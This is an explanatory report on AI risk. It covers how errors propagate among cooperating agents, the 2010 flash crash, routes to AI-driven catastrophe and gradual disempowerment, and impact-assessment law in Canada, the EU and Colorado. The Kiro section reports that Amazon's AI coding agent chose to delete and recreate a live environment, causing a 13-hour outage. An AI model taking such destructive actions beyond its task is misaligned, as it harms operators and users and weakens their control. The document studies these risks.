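In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), a model for predicting how errors spread between agents from measurements of individual agents. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, giving separate scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

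From these scores, REPA estimates two things about each agent:

- **change in input = *A* × changes in the source material and in other agents' messages**
- **change in output = *M* × change in input**

*A* describes how errors reach the agent, and *M* describes how much the agent reduces them or passes them on. Both are tables of numbers because one type of error can turn into another. REPA predicts the change in the final answer by multiplying these effects along each route from the planted error to that answer, then adding the results.

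In a simplified example with one type of error, a researcher agent reads a document with an error of size 1 and passes on 0.8 of it in its notes. A checker reads the notes and passes on half of that error, or 0.4. A writer gives equal weight to the notes and the checker's report, so the error in its input is 0.6, and it passes on nine-tenths of that. The final error is 0.54, of which 0.36 came directly from the notes and 0.18 through the checker. Even a perfect checker would remove only the 0.18, because the writer still reads the uncorrected notes. If the writer read only the checker's report, a perfect checker would remove the whole error.

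Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three of Alibaba's Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents, mainly with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted and measured effects under different conditions, such as where the error entered. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.84, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly. The best simpler method, which predicted the final change directly from the initial one, averaged 0.47.

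REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. In a wider test on ten sets of questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. A developer could use REPA to choose the less fragile of two designs, but not to decide whether either is safe enough.

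Information about the planted error could also have influenced the scores in the prediction experiments, because the scoring model's instructions included it, along with an instruction to ignore it. This affected all the methods compared, so REPA's lead over the simpler ones is more convincing than the 0.84 itself.

REPA can also help with repairs. When the researchers disabled some of the agents in a system, its accuracy fell from about 32% to 17%. Restoring only the agent that REPA identified raised accuracy back to 31%. However, a disabled agent produces an obvious placeholder, and a subtle error would probably be harder to trace.

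#### Why some layouts are more fragile

The results Yu and colleagues report depended most on where an error entered. When only one agent received a factual error, the accuracy of the six layouts fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error was in material that all the agents shared, it fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but still lost 21 to 33 points. A shared document can therefore cause a common-cause failure, as a shared data centre can.

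With shared errors, the layout made a large difference for one of the smaller models. Its accuracy dropped from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback layout, where agents revise their work over a fixed number of rounds. This is one comparison on one model from 2024, so it doesn't establish that meshes are always worse.

Extra connections can reduce or spread errors, depending on how agents combine what they receive. Suppose five agents each accept an error 30% of the time, independently, and report to a sixth. If one mistaken report is enough to mislead the sixth agent, the error gets through 83% of the time. If the sixth agent follows the majority, that falls to 16%. But if all five run on the same model and accept or reject the error together, a majority vote lets it through 30% of the time, no better than a single agent. Agents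 that have all read the same flawed document can also seem to confirm one another.

### The Kiro incident

An agent can also cause harm by taking a wrong action. In mid-December 2025, an outage interrupted one of AWS's own systems for 13 hours. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80% of the company's developers to use Kiro every week.

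In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

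The two accounts are largely compatible. Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but according to Amazon the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. That explains how the environment could be deleted but not why the deletion was attempted, and Amazon's statement does not address that part of the newspaper's report. With an ordinary tool, a person would have had to choose the deletion. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which should help with mistakes by either engineers or agents.

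The incident was small and involved one agent, so it is weak evidence about networks of agents. But it does show that an agent's reach depends heavily on its permissions. A company can check those before deployment more easily than it can predict the agent's choices.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-measured case of automated systems amplifying one another comes from the stock market and did not involve language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest.

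US regulators published their explanation that September. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, puts their value at over $4 billion. The firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

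The rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, first bought many of the contracts, then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their overall holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

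The selling rule has a tipping point. Suppose normal volume is 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to five contracts of extra trading in the next minute. Volume then settles at about 18,000, and the program sells 1,640 contracts a minute instead of 900. If each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of extra trading, 9% of that extra trading is more than one contract, so volume and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell or someone stops it. This loop is like the bank's retraining when *a* is above 1.

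In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded from transaction records that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a later version of the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Testing one of their programs alone would therefore have been unlikely to reveal the danger, which came from how the programs reacted to one another.

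Some traders doubted the official account, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports a view that the rapid reselling may have been a distraction from the real cause. Chilton concluded that no single cause was to blame, since investors were nervous about Europe and buyers were already scarce. The sequence of trades is much better established than how much each cause contributed.

### Missing records from agents in use

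Researchers could study the flash crash in such detail because they had a record of every E-mini transaction from that day and the three days before. No comparable public record seems to exist for AI agents that work together across companies. Yu and colleagues tested agents in a laboratory, with models from one family and fixed connections between agents. Their best system answered far fewer questions correctly than a current commercial product would. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence about how groups of agents fail, and say that even the unreliability of single agents is hard to characterise scientifically.

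A company that owns every agent in a system could close some of this gap by planting errors and recording how far they spread. Once its agents interact with those of customers and suppliers, it can measure only its own part of the network. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can then arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls apply. *R* for the whole network depends on how readily other companies' agents accept an error, and any of those companies can change its model without telling the others.

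## How local failures could add up to a catastrophe

The sudden failures described so far, such as the GPT-4o update and Amazon's cloud failure, ended within days because somebody noticed the problem and could fix it. Unintended effects could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole country or more that its institutions cannot contain, only if that kind of correction failed on a very large scale.

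Local failures could add up to a catastrophe quickly or slowly. A fault shared by many AI systems could stop essential services that nobody can run by hand any more, and people could die before engineers repair it. Or many effects, each tolerable on its own, could gradually weaken the governments, courts, companies and news media that normally correct errors.

### The fast route: a shared fault with no fallback

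The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. AHRQ (2019), a US health-research agency, names the two features that in Perrow's view make a major accident almost inevitable:

- **Complexity:** no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do to the rest of the system.
- **Tight coupling:** the process runs to its own timetable, so once it has started, operators have little chance to stop and think.

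In Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, "normal" means built into the system, not frequent. A *Book Review* of it quotes his explanation, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* applies the theory to banks, hospitals and air transport as well as nuclear plants. AI could make such systems more complex, because its behaviour in new cases is hard to predict. It could also make them more tightly coupled, if agents act on one another's output without waiting for a person.

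An unintended catastrophe on this route would take five steps:

1. Essential services come to depend on one model or supplier, or on models that err alike. Researchers have observed this in hiring and cloud computing, but not across power, water, food and hospitals together.
2. Those services lose their manual fallback, because managers no longer keep enough staff who can do the work without AI. On the scale required, this is conjecture.
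3. A shared fault hits many of the services at once. Amazon's 2025 failure did this with conventional software, and flawed shared documents did it to groups of AI agents in the laboratory.
4. The failures spread to other services faster than operators can understand them. This happened in the flash crash, though only for minutes.
5. Repairs take longer than stocks of fuel, medicine and food last. For a failure that starts with AI, this is also conjecture.

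The second step largely determines whether an outage is a nuisance or a disaster. Suppose a city's hospitals receive 1,000 urgent cases a day and can treat 1,100 with AI. If staff can treat 900 a day without it, a three-day outage leaves 300 people waiting, and the hospitals catch up in another three days. If staff can treat only 300 a day without it, 2,100 people are waiting when the system returns, and catching up takes three weeks. The fault in the AI system is the same in both cases, so no test of the model would reveal the difference.

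Perrow thought better design could help. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he recommended splitting systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this is less efficient. But in a 2011 article for *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, written after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, he concluded that some complex systems can't be made safe and are too dangerous to exist.

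The theory's main weakness is that it gives no estimate of how often accidents will happen. A system with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a century, while a system with a 0.01% chance each year has a 1% chance. Both will have an accident eventually, but only the first is urgent. Air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers are also complex and tightly coupled, and their long records of avoiding catastrophe suggest that good organisation can keep the rate low.

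Several essential services would also have to lose their fallbacks in the same period and then stay down longer than their reserves last. The fast route to catastrophe is possible, but no event recorded so far has come close to completing it.

### The slow route: problems that outpace correction

According to the *Book Review*, Perrow left the main harms of burning fossil fuels out of his theory because they are diffuse and happen by design, not by accident. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could do similarly diffuse damage, and compares it to greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor. An *existential* risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Most discussion is about what she calls *decisive* risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions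 weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

The argument has four premises:

1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions, each well short of catastrophe. Incident databases already record thousands.
2. The economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so a disruption in one can spread to the others. History offers plenty of examples that don't involve AI.
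3. The disruptions make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to reassure during a financial crisis. Experiments have shown amplification within single feedback loops, but amplification across a whole society is so far only a scenario.
4. Society's capacity to correct itself declines until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. This is conjecture.

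Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, which leads to market crashes, riots and wars. The attack is deliberate, so the harm in the story is not purely unintended. But the hypothesis requires only a trigger, and the shared fault of the fast route could be one.

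A simple calculation shows how shocks that are each recoverable could add up. Suppose that 10 serious problems arise each year and that institutions can resolve 12 a year when they have no backlog. Each unresolved problem ties up staff and money, which lowers that capacity by 0.1 problems a year. A shock that leaves 15 problems outstanding cuts capacity to 10.5 a year, still enough to reduce the backlog. If an equal shock follows a year later, the backlog reaches 29.5 and capacity drops to about 9 a year. The backlog then grows every year without any further shock, because capacity is below 10 a year whenever the backlog exceeds 20.

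The result reverses if unresolved problems strengthen the response. If each unresolved problem created enough public pressure to raise capacity by 0.1, institutions would recover from a shock of any size. Kasirzadeh's fourth premise therefore depends on unresolved problems weakening institutions more than the reaction to them strengthens institutions.

That premise has little historical support. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more connected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread across the world, but most economies and governments recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible.

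### Gradual disempowerment

A slow catastrophe might not involve a collapse at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions could keep running, and even seem to prosper, while they stop serving people. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need human labour and thought. In the United States, for instance, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century.
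3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to shape both government policy and public attitudes.
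6. If people lose influence over all these systems together, they may become unable to command resources or change outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

This result can come about without anyone aiming at it and without any AI system seeking power. Each company or government replaces people because rivals that do so would otherwise overtake it. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

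The argument depends most on the third premise. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so the link isn't automatic. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have considerable political influence in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that human officials, police and soldiers still carry out what voters decide, and that AI might replace them too. No country has yet run without such people, so there is no direct test of either view.

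The later steps have appeared only in models. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a society in which highly capable AI allocates resources and institutions gradually lose the expertise to challenge it. In the simulation, the loss became irreversible after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and after 25 to 35 years with standard ones. Sahoo assumed the rates of decline instead of measuring them, so these figures are not forecasts.

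*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found some evidence of change in individual users by tracking chatbot conversations that users had rated. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs became more common from June 2025, and about 4% of conversations showed moderate user vulnerability by November 2025. The trend could partly reflect a change in who used or rated the chatbot. It also doesn't show that any institution has become worse at correcting errors.

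Testing a model before release would reveal little of this process, because every system in it could be doing what its owner wants. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come from how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

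### The case for adaptation and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years. Such delays give people time to notice harm and respond. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

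Two of them had set out a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that this view underestimates how much superintelligent AI could change. The objection matters more for the slow route to catastrophe, since the fast route requires only ordinary systems deployed where their failures are dangerous.

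People may also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička points to machine-breaking by English textile workers in 1811–1812 and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

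This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh mentions feedback that limits damage, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but fear that AI surveillance could suppress it. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he warns that conflict over AI could be highly disruptive. Still, he is right that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say much about how organised opposition might change the outcome.

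The weakest premise in the case for adaptation is that slow change protects people. It probably does while a hospital is deciding whether to adopt an AI system. But once the hospital relies on one, a faulty update can arrive overnight, while hiring and training staff to replace it may take months. Slow institutions also take longer to correct mistakes. Competition can help by keeping alternative suppliers in business, but it also pushes companies to cut the staff who could do the work manually if the system failed.

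Institutions can correct AI errors only if they can still recognise them. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to verify the result. This reliance on AI is an early form of the dependence that the slow route to catastrophe requires, but it does not show that correction has failed. The Consensus also makes societal resilience a separate research priority, because a growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough.

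Societies have so far recovered from every failure of this kind, which suggests that they can adapt to future ones. But they recovered while people could still do most essential work without AI, so this record is a weaker guide to a future in which people can't.

### Warning signs

Several measurements would show whether that ability is declining:

| Warning sign | Possible measure | Worrying trend |
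|---|---|---|
| Loss of manual fallback | Share of the normal workload that staff can handle in a drill with the AI switched off | Falling |
| Slower correction | Days from the first harm to a working fix, for similar faults | Rising |
| Thin reserves | Days a service can run without its AI supplier, minus the days a full recovery takes | Falling, especially below zero |
| Shared dependence | Share of a region's essential services that would stop if one supplier failed | Rising |
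| Less human control | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends unsupervised | Rising |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human control, AI's share of the economy, and the complexity of legislation. No one seems to publish systematic figures on manual fallback or correction times across essential services. A hospital or bank could collect its own by running a yearly drill and logging incidents.

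Average correction times may rise because developers have already eliminated the easy faults, so a fair comparison should use faults of similar difficulty. Nobody knows where the tipping points are. Kasirzadeh leaves that question to future research, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In the earlier example, an observer who saw 15 unresolved problems could not tell whether the limit was 20 or 200, but could see that institutions were resolving 10.5 problems a year instead of 12, which is a better warning than the number of incidents alone.

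## Impact assessment as a legal and organisational procedure

An *impact assessment* is a documented procedure for identifying and judging an AI system's likely effects on people and society, and deciding what to do about them. It should come before people depend on the system. The idea came to AI mainly from environmental protection and human rights. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 38 methods by 2021. Most follow roughly the same steps, from setting the scope to reviewing the result after launch.

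### A worked case

Suppose a housing agency pays benefits to 400,000 households, and about 4,000 of the claims are fraudulent. A supplier offers software that scores every claim once a year. The agency would investigate the 8,000 highest-scoring claims and suspend payments to those households during the investigation, which takes six weeks on average. In a trial on old records, the flagged claims included half of the fraudulent ones.

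The team starts with the scope, which limits what every later step can find. The harm comes from what the agency does after the model flags a claim, so the scope should include the stopped payments, the investigators, the appeals and the supplier that hosts the model. An assessment of the model alone would cover only a tool that catches half of all fraud by checking one claim in fifty. The scope should also include retraining, because the supplier plans to update the model each year with the fraud cases that investigators confirm.

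Next, the team works out whom the tool affects. Of the 8,000 flagged households, 2,000 are committing fraud and 6,000 are honest. Suppose 40,000 claimants live on casual work, and half of the honest households flagged are in this group. The tool then flags honest casual workers about nine times as often as other honest claimants. The team would not see this from the tool's overall accuracy. Children and landlords also lose out when a household's payments stop.

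The team then lists what could go wrong and judges how likely and how severe each harm is. Severity depends on how badly the harm affects each person, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest households fall behind on rent while payments stop | About 300 a year, if 5% of the 6,000 do | High, since an eviction is hard to reverse | Keep paying until an investigator finds evidence of fraud |
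| Casual workers face far more investigations than others | Near certain, given the trial | Moderate, but the same people suffer each year | Remove monthly swings in income from the inputs and test again |
| Retraining concentrates flags on groups that the tool already flags | Likely, but of unknown size | Grows with each update | Also investigate 1,000 unflagged claims a year, chosen at random |
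| Other agencies with the same tool stop a household's other benefits too | Unknown | Very high | Find out who else uses the tool, and treat no flag as evidence |
| The supplier's service fails or its model changes | Occasional | Low, if staff can still choose cases themselves | Keep a manual procedure and require notice of updates |

These likelihoods vary a good deal in quality. The figure of 300 depends on a guess about how many tenants could manage without six weeks of benefit, which the agency could improve by asking some of them. The agency has no figure for the effect of other agencies' decisions. Writing "unknown" is more useful than inventing a probability, because it shows what the agency should find out before launch.

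The team should also estimate the drawbacks of each mitigation. If the benefit averages €150 a week, continuing to pay the 2,000 fraudulent claimants for six weeks costs €1.8 million, some of which the agency may recover. The random checks take up investigators' time and would find only about five frauds a year. Five cases are enough to show that fraud exists outside the flagged groups, but far too few to retrain a model.

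Someone outside the project team should decide whether to release the tool, since the team probably wants to launch it. The agency's director could reject the tool, postpone it or approve it with conditions. In this case she approves it for selecting claims to investigate but not for stopping anyone's payments. She also records that about 6,000 honest households a year will still be investigated.

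The agency publishes the assessment, leaving out details that would help fraudsters avoid being flagged. A tenants' association might reply that investigators' letters frighten some honest people into dropping their claims, a harm the team had missed. The agency also sets a review date and lists changes that would prompt an earlier review, such as retraining the model or adding a second benefit.

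### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Of the risk points, up to 55 come from questions about data, up to 52 from questions about the impact on people, and 8 from questions about the decision itself.

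The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

- **Level I**, little or no impact: up to 25%
- **Level II**, moderate impact: 26–50%
- **Level III**, high impact: 51–75%
- **Level IV**, very high impact: 76–100%

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the benefits tool scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III.

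That single point can greatly change the department's duties, which depend on the level. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before amendments in June 2025, a Level III system needed approval from the head of the department, and a human had to make the final decision. Neither rule applied at Level II. The mitigation points may also have little to do with the main harm. The agency could earn them for audit trails and privacy safeguards and still stop payments to 6,000 honest households.

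Missing knowledge can also lower the score, because staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as if it were low. If the agency could not answer risk questions worth 6 of its 90 points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the tool would drop to Level II without any deduction.

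Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when changes are easy to make, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version. A high score adds duties but does not automatically ban the system. At Level II and above, departments must also have outside experts review the system, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains.

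A low score can exempt a system from most outside scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps staff prioritise work on claims show 30 risk points and a rating of Level I. At that level, the department does not have to get a peer review or tell clients about the system. The rating may well be right, since a tool that reorders a queue usually does less damage than one that refuses benefits, but it is based on the department's own answers.

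### The European Union's two procedures

The EU's AI Act has one procedure for organisations that use high-risk systems and another for developers of the largest models. Article 27 requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. They must complete it before they first use the system. It covers:

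- how, for how long and how often they will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups risk;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Most of the steps in the benefits case fit under these headings. There is no score and no threshold at which the organisation must stop. The organisation sends its results to a national market surveillance authority on a standard form, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database.

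Article 27 exempts one category on the Act's list of high-risk uses, systems for running critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply (*Article 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The operator of a power grid therefore does not have to make this assessment, although a failure there could spread much further than one at a housing agency. Developers of these systems still have other risk-management duties.

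The other procedure applies to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which is close to what propagation means here. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

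In practice, developers have concentrated on a few dangers. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to meet these duties, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide which matter.

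### International methods

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users first analyse the context to decide whether a system needs closer study. They then consult the people affected, assess the risks and draw up a plan to avoid, reduce or repair the harm. They repeat the work as the system or its surroundings change. Governments can use HUDERIA to carry out the Council's treaty on AI, but the method is not binding.

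The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives organisations similar guidance on the timing, responsibilities, documentation and approval of impact assessments. It covers unintended uses, foreseeable misuse and system failures as well as the intended purpose. It sets no requirements, but a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations that adopt it to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and societies.

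### Duties in force, postponed and repealed

The EU has postponed its fundamental rights assessments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

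Public bodies may have even longer to comply. If the housing agency were in the EU and launched its tool in March 2027, it would have until 2 August 2030, unless the tool's design changed significantly after the duties began. The agency would probably still need a data protection impact assessment under existing privacy law. The 2026 regulation lets organisations reuse relevant parts of that document in the fundamental rights assessment, which saves work but may encourage them to focus mainly on privacy.

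The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the 2026 regulation did not postpone obligations on general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the EU therefore requires assessments from the developers of the largest models but not yet from public agencies that use AI to decide who gets a benefit.

| Procedure | Who assesses, and when | Who checks | After a bad result | Status in December 2026 |
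|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, at the start of design and before launch | A senior official, plus outside experts from Level II | Stricter duties | In force |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies, before first use | A national authority receives the results | No set consequence | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Developers of the largest models, throughout the model's life | The EU's AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict the model | In force |
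| HUDERIA | Whoever adopts it, repeatedly | Depends on national rules | A mitigation plan | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Whoever adopts it, at times they choose | The organisation's own managers | Up to the organisation | Voluntary |

Colorado went further than the EU and dropped its requirement for impact assessments. A 2024 state AI law would have made many companies carry them out, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that a new act repealed and replaced those provisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the new act does not require impact assessments, risk-management programmes or reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people that they use automated decision-making and give them information after an unfavourable decision. The new act takes effect on 1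 January 2027.

If a private landlord in Colorado used the housing agency's tool, a rejected tenant would receive an explanation under the new law. The explanation could reveal an error in their own case, but not that the tool rejects casual workers nine times as often as others, because no single tenant sees the other decisions.

### Questions about feedback, shared errors and suppliers

None of these procedures systematically covers how effects spread. Canada's questionnaire comes closest to covering feedback loops, since departments must state whether the algorithm will learn and evolve as they use it. Their answers would reveal the yearly retraining in the benefits case. But they could fail to reveal a loop that runs through two systems, where one tool's model never changes but its flags determine which frauds investigators find, and those findings are used to train the other.

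The relevant wording in EU law is outside Article 27, in the 2026 regulation, which allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The housing agency could use such data to check whether each retraining increased a minority's share of flags. Under the regulation, however, this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

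The procedures cover suppliers more fully. Canadian departments must state who developed the system. At higher levels, the directive also required plans to continue the service if the system became unavailable, and the government had to keep the right to test proprietary software. The 2026 EU regulation strengthens a duty on companies that supply models or components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. These rules help an organisation understand its own supplier, but do not help it find out whether its main and backup suppliers rent the same data centre.

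The largest gap in impact assessment is errors shared across organisations, because each organisation assesses its own systems separately. Suppose 50 agencies rent the same model, and each correctly estimates that a bad update would delay 2,000 of its cases and that it could clear them within a week. Each delay is manageable on its own, but together the agencies would delay 100,000 cases at once, and a family that depends on four of the agencies could lose most of its income. No agency has to add up these figures, and few would know whom to ask for them. A regulator could add them up if it collected every assessment and recorded which model each system used.

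Assessments that start from one system and one purpose suit general-purpose models particularly poorly. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests working from broad scenarios to specific ones. For example, an assessor would start with law enforcement, then examine facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence separately. The paper argues that a general-purpose model with systemic risk needs a wider set of scenarios than a high-risk system with one purpose. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the number of scenarios grows quickly. The developer also may not know how customers use the model, while customers, who know their own use, usually can't examine the model.

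For AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, EU officials applying the 2026 regulation start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. These cover the risks of a whole service, including effects on public debate, so they could pick up harm to third parties such as news publishers. They do not cover a model that reaches people through thousands of smaller businesses.

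### Compliance and usefulness in practice

There is little evidence on how well organisations carry out these procedures. Soon after Canada introduced its requirement, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment existed, from the Treasury Board itself, though it was too early for a fair test. In the directive's third review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still wanted stronger oversight, better assessments that were easier to find, and a public register of automated decision systems. Without a full list of systems, outsiders cannot tell how many assessments are missing.

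The government has acted on some of this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of departments' compliance. By May 2026, the questionnaire's instructions required departments to approve and regularly update their assessments.

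New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits, not full impact assessments. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice for applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation, and the public cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

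User studies show that a better template can produce a more informative report. Bogucka and colleagues developed a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts from a large technology company, then filled it in for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Another 8 practitioners and 5 experts gave the template average ratings of 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5 on four criteria. They found that it gave more complete information and covered a broader range of impacts than a report with a typical existing structure.

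The study was small, all the practitioners worked for one company, and the ratings measure what readers thought of the report, not whether it identified the harms the app would cause. Bogucka and colleagues note that public evaluations of templates are rare. A stronger test would compare the harms listed in many assessments with those that later occurred, much as Allmendinger and colleagues compared company filings with AI incidents. No such study of impact assessments seems to exist.

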